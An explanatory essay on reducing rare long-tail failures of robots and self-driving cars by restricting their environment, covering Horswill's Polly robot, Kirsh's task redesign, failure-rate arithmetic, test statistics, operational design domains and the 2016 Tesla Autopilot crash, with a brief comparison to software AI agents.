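# Structuring the environment to reduce rare robot failures, and whether software gives AI agents the same advantage

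## Why rare situations decide whether a robot can be relied on

Robots work best in places that people have arranged to suit them. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates inside a closed box whose designers chose the shape of the racks, the path of the water and the temperature, and its owner does the awkward work of scraping and loading. A robot that washes up by hand in an unfamiliar kitchen has to find the sink, tell a dirty bowl from a bowl of fruit, hold a wet glass without dropping it, and cope if someone has left a bread knife under the foam.

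The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the dishwasher's arrangement "enveloping". In robotics, an envelope is the space a robot can reach. *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (Floridi, 2011) extends the word to any surroundings that people fit to a machine's limited abilities. Someone who buys a dishwasher buys the robot and its envelope together; in industry, the envelope is the factory building. Floridi also argued that drones and driverless vehicles were getting around more easily because their surroundings had come to suit them, not because the machines had become intelligent. That seems a fair account of 2011, but it is less complete now because the machines have also improved a good deal.

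*π0.5* (2025) reports that robots running the model of that name put dishes in the sink in three real homes that were absent from the training data. Performance still varies widely by task. In the simulated kitchens of *ZimaBlue* (2026), a more recent robot model closed a fridge in 96% of 50 trials, loaded a dishwasher in 54% and packed a set of identical lunches in 6%. Most owners would find even a 54% success rate too low for a household appliance.

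### Failure cases and the long tail

A failure case is a kind of situation in which the machine does its task wrongly, does harm, or gets stuck. Engineers repair kinds of failure rather than single events. A robot that drops one glass has had an accident, but dropping every glass that is both wet and stemmed is a failure case, and engineers can collect such glasses and train the robot on them.

Some failure cases are odd. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. But many involve ordinary things, according to Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training hadn't included rain or construction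 zones.

Other cases come from ordinary things in an unfamiliar combination. A person resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign may be a pedestrian waiting to cross, in which case a car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. If the pole is loose and the person is a road worker holding it, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any reasonable set of training data contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain enough examples of both scenes to teach the difference. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* similarly attributes the failures of autonomous vessels, drones and robots to unusual combinations of starting conditions, sensor noise and surroundings. The number of combinations grows quickly, and 20 features of a kitchen with two possible states each already give more than a million different kitchens.

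Developers fix frequent cases first because these cases turn up early in testing and supply plenty of examples to learn from, and because each repair prevents many failures. After some rounds of this, the situations that still cause trouble are mostly ones that testing seldom or never produced. These make up the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together account for a large share of failures. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, name this "long-tail challenge" as one critical bottleneck that keeps self-driving cars from matching the safety of human drivers.

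A talk by Koopman (2018) uses invented numbers to show why patience alone may not help. Suppose that two self-driving cars each meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles, and each drives a billion test miles.

- The first car is exposed to 100 kinds of surprise. Each kind turns up once in 100 million miles, so the test produces every one of them about ten times and, with luck, the engineers fix them all.
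- The second car is exposed to 100,000 kinds, and each turns up once in 100 billion miles. The same test uncovers about 1% of them. When the engineers have fixed every problem they saw, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

Up to the end of the test the two cars have the same record, and nothing in the overall failure rate tells them apart. (A count of repeats would: the first car keeps meeting the same surprises, while the second car's are nearly all new.)

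Which of the two a real machine resembles is an empirical question. Koopman's slide put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", but he is less tentative in a later essay. He writes that self-driving companies, after spending tens of billions of dollars, have realised that there are too many rare cases to catch them all. He adds that retraining a system on a known failure does not always fix it. He speculates that when a system learns its whole behaviour in one piece, it is hard to work out which new data would remove an unwanted behaviour.

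People also encounter situations they have never seen before, but drivers mostly cope, partly because they notice that something feels wrong and slow down while they work it out. Koopman argues that machine-learning systems tend to be over-confident in these situations. A machine may therefore continue at full speed into a scene it has no basis for handling, and the rarity of such failures is only limited reassurance when they can injure someone.

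### From a demonstration to a year of service

A demonstration shows common cases, usually ones the demonstrator chose. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a robot video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot yet do. Even an honest demonstration is weak evidence because it is short. A robot that fails one time in four will still complete ten trials without a failure about 6% of the time. A robot that succeeds 99 times in 100 would look flawless in a demonstration, but at two loads of dishes a day it would botch about seven loads a year.

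Public contests are harder to cherry-pick, but their events can be simpler than everyday tasks. At the World Humanoid Robot Games 2026 in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University points out that a running track is predictable and the finish line doesn't move. A shirt, by contrast, changes shape as soon as a robot lifts one corner. Fung thinks no robot can yet reliably do all of the laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing, and he would rather know how long a robot can keep working before someone has to step in.

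Such figures are rarer than videos, and they are sobering. In December 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence released videos of a robot scrubbing a greasy pan, turning a sock inside out and using a key. Alongside them, in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the company reported an average success rate of 52% over the challenge tasks and said it had not done everything possible to raise that rate. Average progress through a task was 72%, but that figure counts each success as 100%, so the failed attempts got only about 42% of the way on average.

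Partial progress on a task may also be worth less than it appears. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark that tests robots in simulation and on real hardware, found that partial progress rarely led to a finished task in the real world. Human operators steering the robots remotely did much better, so the tasks were possible. The failures came partly from difficulty with precise alignment, handling contact, moving from one step to the next and recovering from small errors.

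Changing the task causes more failures. *RoboWits* (2026) trained a model called π0 on 200 real demonstrations of each of three tasks, then altered the tasks so that the learned solution no longer worked. Success dropped sharply on the real robot, as it had in simulation. π0 is now an old model, and it also struggled with some of the unaltered tasks. On four harder ones in simulation, its success rate never exceeded 26%. The size of the drop may therefore be different for current systems, but their success would probably still fall, since the training included no altered tasks and tasks in a home change every day.

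Engineers sometimes describe progress toward reliability in nines, where 90% is one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three, and so on. Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led Tesla's work on self-driving, describes a "march of nines" in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He says each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. A system can be ready to demonstrate after the first nine, when most of the work is still to come.

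Rare situations may be part of why robotics forecasts have been so inaccurate. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of these forecasts. In 1983, for example, a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister predicted that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

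Companies that put robots into service today often use people to make up for what the robots can't yet do reliably. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics rents out a humanoid cleaner for $30 an hour, in a pilot open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. De La Cruz (2026) reported in *Present-Day Developments* that one customer thought the robot did a solid job, but a human operator was steering it from elsewhere, so its work is little evidence of what a robot can do alone in a stranger's home. Companies also use remote help in commercial work that robots do mostly by themselves. A firm that packs customers' orders with robots running Physical Intelligence's models reports steady gains in success rate and speed, and keeps a remote team to step in when a robot goes wrong.

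### A more capable machine or a simpler world

A home is an open world, a setting where kinds of situation can arise that nobody listed in advance. The opposite is a structured environment, which somebody has arranged or restricted so that fewer kinds of situation can reach the machine. The difference is one of degree. A hospital corridor is more structured than a street and less structured than a welding cell. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a Chinese household robot loading a dishwasher in a model apartment in Wuhan in June 2026. The apartment presumably lies somewhere between a laboratory and a lived-in flat. By then the developer had also placed a first batch of 100 robots in household tests, which should be much more informative.

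One of the two broad ways to deal with the long tail is to build a more capable machine, so that unforeseen situations no longer cause failures. Most current research takes this approach, and it is making progress. *π0.7* (2026) describes how Physical Intelligence asked its newer model to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot made a few false starts and completed part of the job. It did much better once a person talked it through the steps, and the company then used those instructions to train the system to manage without the person. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues, less hopefully, that wider training data and better prior knowledge will not be enough by themselves, because a robot in service also needs a way to detect that it is failing before the damage is done.

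The other way is to leave the machine as it is and simplify its surroundings. This approach is older and, by the number of machines in use, more successful. Typical industrial robots follow fixed scripts with minimal sensing and no learning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, which put new installations at around 500,000 a year. Such limited robots work because the production line brings each part to a predictable position, so they don't have to find parts in a heap.

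The simpler world is the subject here, and in physical settings it comes in four main forms.

- A statement of operating conditions, which engineers call an operational design domain, sets out where, when and in what circumstances an automated system is designed to function.
- A geofence is a boundary on a map that a machine's software forbids it to cross, or warns it about; robotaxi companies use geofences to limit where their cars drive.
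- A purpose-built building, such as a warehouse laid out for robots, keeps out much of what the robots could not handle.
- A fixture is a device that holds or presents an object in a known position, so that the robot need not find it.

### Agents that work in software

Much of the recent interest in artificial intelligence concerns AI agents, which do not need a body. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools. It might search a database, edit a file, or run a program and read the result. It often acts through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of typed commands that lets one program use another. "Typed" means that each command accepts only inputs of a stated kind, so a command to book a room might require a date and reject anything else. Developers can also run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant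 to contain a program's effects, which they can usually reset if the agent damages it.

At first glance, APIs and sandboxes resemble the devices robot engineers use. An API is like a fixture because it presents each object in a known form, and a sandbox is partly like a geofence and partly like a purpose-built room. This resemblance is the basis for the claim that AI agents have by default an advantage that robot builders must pay to construct.

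A recent experiment gives the claim some support but also complicates it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues put five Claude models from the AI company Anthropic through six everyday scenarios twice, once as written hypotheticals and once with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written version. When controlling the robot, they often failed to understand their environment, and one of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in a real house. Because the robot was simulated, both versions ran entirely on computers, yet the models did far worse in one of them. A setting is evidently not easy just because it is made of software. The written version was probably easier because its author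 had already picked out what mattered and put it into words.

Two questions remain. How much does a structured environment help, given its cost and the failures that still occur in it? And does software give AI agents such an environment by default, or only where someone has deliberately built one?

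## How a restricted environment lowers the failure rate

Every robot depends on certain facts about its surroundings, and often nobody has written them down. Ian Horswill's *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* (1995) proposed a method for identifying them. He tried it on Polly, a robot he had built to give tours of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Polly* (1993) describes how the robot patrolled the corridors and introduced itself to anyone it met. Visitors who wanted a tour had to wave a foot, because the camera pointed at the floor and could see only their legs.

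### A robot and its habitat

Horswill calls the set of environments in which an agent works its habitat. He calls two agents conditionally equivalent if they behave equivalently in every environment that meets a given condition. For example, a costly general-purpose robot and a cheap specialised one can behave indistinguishably in a suitable building, though the cheap one might fail elsewhere.

Polly's most basic problem was steering away from obstacles, so it had to determine whether there was more free floor to its left or its right. A common solution uses two cameras. Software finds distinctive features, usually edges, in both images and matches them. It uses the shift between the two views to calculate how far away each feature is, then projects the features onto a map of the floor. Any part of the map without features counts as free.

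This takes a lot of computing, and it works poorly on a plain office carpet, which has no features to match. The cameras therefore measure nothing in the region that matters most, and the software has to treat the featureless surface as flat. That assumption works for office floors, but the software would also treat the edge of a smooth, evenly coloured cliff as flat. The apparently general method also depended on an unstated assumption about the building.

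Horswill replaced it in three steps, each of which is safe only under a stated condition.

1. The robot only compares left with right, so it doesn't need distances in metres. Any quantity that always rises with distance will do.
2. If every obstacle rests on a flat floor, objects that are farther away appear higher in the picture. Height in the image can therefore replace distance.
3. If the floor has no visible texture and the obstacles do, a simple edge detector can tell one from the other.

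The resulting procedure is short. The software starts at the bottom of each column of the image and moves up until it reaches an edge. The height of that edge roughly measures how much floor is free in that direction, and the robot turns toward the side with the taller columns. Polly did this about 15 times a second on images of 64 by 48 pixels, using hardware that would have cost less than $10,000 to duplicate.

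A plain obstacle also meets the texture condition if it differs from the carpet in brightness and is fully in view, because its outline triggers the edge detector. The flat-floor condition also rules out obstacles that overhang the patch of floor they stand on, such as a pyramid balanced on its point and, presumably, most tables.

In symbols, let g be the general robot, s the specialised one, H the habitat of each, and C₁ to Cₙ the conditions. Then

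H(s) ⊇ H(g) ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

The specialised robot works wherever the general robot works and all the conditions hold. It may also work in other places, for instance because a condition was stronger than necessary.

Horswill analysed the way Polly found its route in the same manner. The full list pairs each condition with the work it saved.

| Condition | What the robot could do without |
|---|---|
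| Obstacles rest on a flat floor | Measuring distance directly |
| The floor is plain and obstacles are not | A general method of recognising obstacles |
| The building is a network of corridors, and every goal is a junction | Planning a path through every position on the floor |
| The corridors form a grid | Planning a route at all (it compares its own coordinates with the goal's) |
| The robot soon faces the way it is going | Remembering which direction it had chosen |

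A list like this helps an engineer adapt the robot to a new environment. On a patterned carpet, only the condition in the second row fails, so the engineer can replace the edge detector with a detector that recognises the carpet by its colour and leave everything else unchanged.

Polly's record fits the analysis quite well. The steering system had hundreds of hours of service, and it worked on every floor of the building where Horswill tested it except the ninth, which was so shiny that the robot braked for reflections of the ceiling lights. Strong shadows also made it brake. It could mistake the boundary between two carpets of different colours for an obstacle, so Horswill had to add a special rule. On a visit to Brown University, it had trouble in dim light and where the line between floor and wall was too faint to detect. Braking for a reflection wastes a little time, but missing a wall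 can cause a collision.

Polly's place recognition was more fragile, because it relied partly on matching stored pictures that had to show the scene from the same viewpoint. Polly recognised the kitchen in eight of ten trials when heading west. After someone moved the water bottles in the doorway, it couldn't recognise the kitchen from that side at all.

### Changing the task instead of the machine

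Horswill designed Polly to suit the laboratory building as it was, with level floors and straight corridors that people also find easy to get around. In *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh considers the opposite approach, in which a creature changes its surroundings to suit its existing abilities.

Kirsh describes a task as a network whose points are states of the world and whose links are actions that lead from one state to another. A creature completes the task by getting from a starting state to a goal. Redesigning the task means changing the network, and Kirsh gives four ways to do it. His examples are animals and people, but robotic ones are easy to find.

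One way to lower the failure rate is to remove difficult starting states. A beaver that rejects streams too difficult to dam gets better results, both on average and in the worst case, without becoming a better builder. An operator who keeps a delivery robot indoors on snowy days does the same. Kirsh also counts routine maintenance as a way of removing these states. People do some of this maintenance when they pick cables off the floor before starting a robot vacuum.

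Another way to structure the environment is to change the available actions. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs and use them to pull insects out of holes they could not otherwise search. A hospital can let a delivery robot operate the lifts by radio, so that it no longer has to find and press a small button.

Another approach is to change the consequences of actions, or what the creature knows about them. Kirsh's example is a lion that climbs a hill before attacking a herd, to see which side offers the better prey. In his figures, the look raises the expected value of the hunt from 4.5 to 5, so it is worthwhile if the climb itself subtracts less than 0.5. A robot that photographs the inside of a cupboard before reaching in makes a similar trade. Engineers can also change consequences physically, for example by adding a raised rim to a table so that a cup pushed to the edge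 stays on it.

Finally, structuring an environment can mean adding choice points, which makes the network larger. Once chimpanzees have stone hammers, they can distinguish nuts that need a hammer from nuts that don't, and decide to sort them. Similarly, lay-bys on a mine road give a driverless truck with a fault somewhere to stop and wait.

Kirsh separately discusses changes that leave the network as it is but make it easier to think about. In the game of 15, two players take turns picking cards numbered 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Laying the cards out in a magic square turns the game into noughts and crosses, which has the same structure and is far easier to play. A large printed label can likewise make it easier for a robot to choose between similar boxes.

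All of these arrangements need upkeep. Kirsh points out that objects tend to scatter, so plans that rely on finding things in their places will fail unless someone keeps putting them back. A change that helps with one task can also hurt another, as when a nut-cracking stone left in a convenient spot alerts predators.

### The arithmetic of exclusion

The effect on reliability is easiest to see with a formula. Suppose that every situation a robot meets belongs to some type, such as "box on a shelf" or "box with a torn side". Let f be the share of encounters that belong to a given type, and let q be the chance that the robot fails when it meets one. The overall failure rate R is the sum over all types:

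R = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + f₃q₃ + …

Training the robot lowers q, and so does a readable label, which requires no change to the robot. Removing starting states lowers f, to zero if the exclusion is perfect. The formula counts all failures equally, which is reasonable for dropped boxes but not for cars. Koopman stresses that risk matters more than frequency when lives are at stake, and in those cases each term should also be multiplied by the harm done.

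In an invented example, common types make up 99% of a robot's encounters, and the robot fails on them 1 time in 100,000. The other 1% consists of 10,000 rare types that each turn up once in a million encounters, and the robot fails on these half the time.

- The common types contribute 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 0.00001.
- The rare types contribute 10,000 × 0.000001 × 0.5, or 0.005.

The failure rate is therefore about 1 in 200, so a robot with 1,000 daily encounters will fail about five times a day. Although it handles 99% of its encounters almost perfectly, the other 1% cause 99.8% of the failures.

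Now suppose the owners rearrange the building so that 9,500 of the rare types can't occur. The remaining 500 contribute 0.00025, and the common types still contribute about 0.00001. The robot also has slightly fewer encounters, so the sum has to be divided by 0.9905, which gives a failure rate of about 1 in 3,800, or about one failure every four days. To get the same result by training, engineers would have to cut the robot's chance of failure on each of the 10,000 rare types from 50% to about 2.5%.

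Exclusions are seldom perfect. Customers wander into staff areas, and someone props open a gate. Leakage is the share of excluded situations that reach the machine anyway. Even 5% leakage adds 0.00024 to the failure rate, nearly doubling it to about 1 in 2,000. Almost half of the failures then come from situations the designers thought they had excluded.

The true failure rate could be higher, because developers have little reason to train a robot for situations it is never supposed to meet. If the robot failed in every leaked situation instead of half of them, the rate would be about 1 in 1,350.

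One defence is to have the machine detect when it is outside the conditions it can handle. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) describes a pair of programs that do this. A "doer" performs the task and need not be trustworthy. A much simpler "checker", built to a higher safety standard, triggers a safe response when the machine leaves a region known to be safe. Engineers can keep the checker simple by making that region smaller than necessary. The machine can still end up outside the conditions it can handle, but the result may be a stop instead of an accident. This works best for things that are easy to measure, such as speed. Koopman's diagram of how to validate each part of a self-driving car has three question marks next to the machine-learning part.

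### Whether rare situations carry much weight

Rare types dominate in the example above by construction, but they do not dominate in all real systems. Some of the best data on rare faults suggest the opposite pattern.

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used software products. Cobb and Mills reanalysed his figures in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control* (1990), grouping the faults by how long a typical user would wait to encounter one. Faults that a user would encounter at most once in about 1,580 years accounted for 61.6% of the repairs but only 2.9% of the failures that typical users would see. Faults with a wait of five years or less accounted for 1.4% of the repairs and 53.7% of the failures. The pattern was similar in all nine products.

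For software like this, fixing a few common faults would remove more than half of the failures. The many rare faults together caused few failures, so steering users away from rare situations would achieve almost nothing.

Rare faults together cause fewer failures than common ones unless the number of faults grows as fast as their frequency falls. Between Adams's most frequent group and his rarest, frequency falls about 3,000-fold while the number of faults rises only about 80-fold. In Koopman's example of two imaginary cars, the second meets a thousand times as many kinds of surprise as the first, but each kind is a thousand times rarer, so both cars meet surprises equally often.

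Adams's result doesn't apply directly to robots. He could count only the faults that some customer had triggered, so the very rarest are missing. A mainframe program in the early 1980s also presumably received a narrower range of inputs than a robot does in a street. And a manufacturer encounters rare faults more often than any single user does. A fault that each user would meet once in 5,000 years turns up about once a year among 5,000 users. Still, the data show that a long list of rare problems isn't enough to justify an expensive restriction.

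### Why a test tells engineers more in a smaller domain

Restricting the environment also affects how much engineers can learn from tests before a machine enters service. By the rule of three, if a machine gets through n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because a machine with failure rate p gets through n trials without a failure with a probability of about e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. So 300 clean loads of dishes are good evidence that a robot fails less than once in 100 loads, but far too few to show that it fails less than once in 10,000.

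Testing for rare, serious failures requires a very large number of miles. For a target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles, Koopman suggests testing for three to ten times that distance. The upper end is a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

The rule gives the same test length for a warehouse as for a city, so restricting the domain doesn't shorten the test needed to demonstrate a given failure rate. But it can make the test a better predictor of how the machine will perform in service, because the rule holds only if situations occur in the same proportions in the test as they will in service.

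John Musa, a software reliability engineer at Bell Laboratories, called such a set of proportions an operational profile. It lists the things a system will have to do, with the probability of each. A profile for a packing robot might be 70% boxes, 25% bags and 5% tubes, and testers would then draw their trials at random in those proportions. Cobb and Mills favour this kind of testing over trying to exercise every path through a program. They calculate from Adams's data that it is about 21 times as effective at lengthening the average time between failures, because testers spend their effort on the faults that users meet.

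That calculation depends on the light tail in Adams's data. Course slides from Colorado State University (2020) warn that testing by operational profile will not exercise rare and special cases, which are the main cause of failures in highly reliable systems. The slides recommend it for quick, limited testing, and advise probing rare combinations when very high reliability is needed. The packing robot's owners could easily need that much reliability. In the invented example, a tester who followed the profile would spend 99% of the trials on types that cause 0.2% of the failures.

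Testers can search for rare cases instead of waiting for them to occur. DNV describes using a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to learn where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies, so that testers can run more tests near it. Simulators and test tracks also help, although Koopman notes that both cover only the situations someone has thought of. A restricted domain has a clear advantage here because it leaves fewer types of rare case to list and test. If 500 types remain and the engineers can name them, they can try each one 20 times in 10,000 trials. With 10,000 types they would need 200,000 trials, and in an open world they could not write a complete list.

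### Estimating what nobody has seen

Suppose the engineers have no list and run the robot for a million encounters, noting each new type as it appears. A type that occurs on average once in a million encounters has about a 37% chance of not appearing. That leaves about 3,700 of the 10,000 rare types unseen in the open world, and about 180 of the 500 in the restricted one.

Unseen types account for about 37% of failures in both places. If the engineers perfectly repaired every type of failure they had observed, the open-world robot would still fail about once in 540 encounters, compared with about once in 9,800 for the robot in the restricted building.

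If the open-world team tested for longer, it too would have only about 180 unseen types left after about four million encounters. But by then it would have had to deal with some 9,800 types of failure, compared with about 320 for the other team. Repairs are expensive and can cause new failures. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most of the failures he studied to an earlier attempt to fix something else. In this example, then, restricting the environment mainly saves repairs rather than testing time. It would save more testing time if the types were rarer, since almost no test would find a type that occurs once in 100 billion miles.

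In practice nobody knows the true frequencies, but Good–Turing estimation works without them. It estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a type never seen before by dividing the number of types that have appeared exactly once by the total number of encounters. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it largely to Alan Turing.

In the example's open world, about 3,700 types would appear exactly once in a million encounters. The estimated chance that the next encounter is a new type is therefore 0.37%, or about one in 270, which agrees with the true figure. In the restricted building, about 180 types would appear once, so a new type would appear about every 5,400 encounters. The same method applies to Koopman's two cars. After their billion test miles, the chance that the next surprise would be new is almost zero for the car with 100 kinds of surprise.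 It is about 99% for the car with 100,000 kinds, because about 990 of its 1,000 surprises would have occurred only once.

The estimate depends on how people sort encounters into types. The share that counts as new can range from almost all, if every torn box is its own type, to almost none, if all boxes are one type. The types have to reflect the differences that affect the machine, and engineers may not know what those are until it fails.

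### Where the calculation can go wrong

The rule of three and the unseen-type estimates assume that encounters are independent, like throws of a die. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) warns that some failures are neither random nor independent. A snowstorm, for example, brings slippery ground, dirty sensors and people in heavy coats together. Koopman's later essay gives the example of a power cut that leaves many robotaxis needing human help at once, when there may not be enough staff to provide it.

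Dependence between encounters also means that a test provides less evidence than the number of encounters suggests. A robot may have 30,000 encounters in a month, but only 30 days of weather. If nothing goes wrong, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate per encounter, but for a failure that depends on the day's weather, the upper bound is one bad day in ten. A restricted environment can help a good deal if it removes the shared cause, as a roof keeps off snow.

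Frequencies can also change. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that each change to the operating environment and each software update may invalidate earlier experience. In the worked example, suppose that one of the 500 remaining rare types is a parcel in a shiny bag, and a supplier starts using that bag for 1 order in 100. This type alone now causes a failure in 1 encounter in 200, which brings the overall rate back to about 1 in 190 and cancels the benefit of excluding 9,500 types.

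Rerunning the old tests would not reveal such a problem. Koopman and colleagues discuss a related trap called the pesticide paradox, in which developers rerun the same simulation and fix bugs until the system passes. The system then no longer has the bugs those tests can find, but it may still fail in situations that differ only slightly from the tested ones. Developers may be more likely to fall into this trap in a small, fixed domain because the same tests seem to cover everything.

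The largest uncertainty is which types the owners exclude. The example gave every rare type the same 50% chance of failure, so it didn't matter which 9,500 they removed. Suppose instead that the robot always fails on half of the rare types and never fails on the other half. The open-world failure rate is still 1 in 200. If the owners happen to remove all the dangerous types and 4,500 harmless ones, the rate falls to about 1 in 100,000. If they remove all the harmless types and 4,500 dangerous ones, it falls only to about 1 in 1,900, which is about 50 times higher.

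Operators will tend to choose restrictions that are easy to describe and enforce, such as no driving in snow, in darkness or on motorways. Those conditions may well cause many failures. But it is much harder to write a rule that excludes a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, because the parts of that scene are ordinary and could appear on almost any street.

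## The operational design domain as a statement of working conditions

Companies that build automated vehicles write their restrictions into an operational design domain (ODD), the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". The conditions can include weather, place, time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. This is the usual definition, and it comes from J3016, the document in which the engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into levels. The British Standards Institution repeats it in its glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023).

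The levels determine who has to notice when the conditions no longer hold. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but a person has to watch the road the whole time. A Level 3 system drives by itself and may signal a person to take over. A Level 4 vehicle needs no person as long as it stays inside its ODD. A Level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere, so its ODD would have no limits.

An ODD resembles Horswill's habitat, but it covers the environments in which the makers say a machine should work, rather than those in which it does. The makers may be wrong, or they may be cautious and leave out places where the machine would work well.

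### What goes into an ODD

The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sorts the conditions into the same three groups as the British specification PAS 1883, published three years earlier.

- Scenery is whatever stays in one place, such as roads, junctions, lane markings and traffic lights. A bridge that opens for ships is scenery too, because its location doesn't change.
- Environmental conditions are weather, light, particles in the air such as smoke, and data connections.
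- Dynamic elements are the things that move, including the vehicle itself.

The table gives a short ODD for an imaginary shuttle in a business park. Its lane and speed figures follow an example in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), which presents an ODD written as computer code so that software can check it for errors.

| Group | Attribute | Permitted |
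|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Area | Roads inside the park, except the loading yard |
| Scenery | Lanes | At least 2.8 m wide, with clear markings |
| Scenery | Junctions | T-junctions without traffic lights |
| Environment | Rain | None, or less than 2.5 mm an hour |
| Environment | Snow, ice and fog | None |
| Environment | Light | Daylight |
| Environment | Connection | Working link to the control room |
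| Moving things | Other road users | Cars, vans, cyclists and pedestrians |
| Moving things | Shuttle's own speed | Up to 15 km/h in the dry, 8 km/h in rain |

The last row links two attributes. In a similar example from ISO, a vehicle may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

The table doesn't mention smoke, so the shuttle may drive through smoke only if the definition is permissive, meaning that unlisted conditions are allowed. Skoglund and colleagues chose a restrictive definition, which allows only listed conditions. That seems the safer choice for a machine that will meet conditions nobody thought of.

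Broad wording can also permit conditions the author didn't intend. Under the ISO standard, naming a zone includes everything inside it except what is explicitly excluded. Permitting "rain" without giving a limit permits cloudbursts. More detail helps, but Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, warns that detailed descriptions can become too large to handle. He suggests starting with a coarse description and refining the parts that turn out to affect the vehicle. He also notes that no one who has published a list of attributes would claim it is complete.

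### Stated conditions and actual conditions

A vehicle's operational domain is the set of conditions it actually meets, which is usually larger than its ODD. Shakeri (2024) argues in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* that engineers often confuse the two. He also considers the standards' term "ODD taxonomy" a misnomer, because the standards classify features of the world, while an ODD belongs to a particular vehicle and changes whenever its engineers change a sensor.

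Shakeri's definitions use a little set theory. Each attribute A₁ to Aₙ has a set of possible values, D₁ to Dₙ, and the operational domain is every combination of them:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

Suppose the only attributes are road type (motorway, regional or rural) and whether a pedestrian is present. The operational domain then has six members. A specification is a list of statements about the attributes, such as "the road is a motorway" and "no pedestrian is present". The ODD is the subset of the operational domain for which all the statements are true. In this example, its only member is a motorway with no pedestrian.

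At any moment the vehicle is in one combination, the current operational domain (COD). Monitoring the ODD means checking whether the specification is true of it:

COD ∈ ODD if and only if the specification is true of the COD

The check is only as reliable as the vehicle's measurements. If a camera misses a pedestrian on the motorway, the software records an empty road and the check passes. A vehicle with no smoke detector can't check a rule about smoke.

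ISO also uses the term "target operational domain" for the conditions where a vehicle will be deployed. The business park gets snow in January whether or not the shuttle's ODD includes it, so the operator needs a plan for snow. According to the standard, no ODD will in practice cover every attribute or occurrence in such a place.

### What should happen at the edge

Hawkins says a developer must demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. It can do this by handing control to a human driver or by reaching a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop.

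ISO adds a third response, a degraded mode in which the vehicle continues with reduced abilities, for example at a lower speed. The vehicle should also detect the boundary before reaching it. At 70 km/h, giving a driver ten seconds' notice means recognising the problem about 190 metres ahead, which is feasible for the end of a mapped motorway but much less so for a patch of fog.

The shuttle might slow to 8 km/h when its rain sensor measures 1 mm an hour. At 2 mm an hour, the software might predict that rainfall will soon exceed the limit, and the shuttle would then pull into the next lay-by, stop and alert the control room. This resembles Koopman's pairing of a "doer" with a simple "checker", and it works because rainfall is easy to measure.

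Stopping isn't always safe. When the Autopilot system in a 2016 Tesla got no response from an incapacitated driver, it slowed the car to a stop in its travel lane and switched on the hazard lights.

ISO also calls for tests on both sides of the boundary, including tests of whether the system refuses to start outside its ODD. But writing an ODD doesn't stop anyone from using the machine outside it. The ISO standard doesn't set out how vehicles should monitor their conditions, and J3016 only defines the term "ODD".

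### Crashes outside the stated conditions

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, documented the consequences in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The report covers a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A lorry turned left across a highway, and a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, drove under its trailer at 74 mph, killing the car's driver.

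Autopilot could not detect crossing traffic. The owner's manual said to use it only on limited-access roads, where such traffic shouldn't occur, but the software let the driver use it on other roads. In the 37 minutes Autopilot was on, it detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

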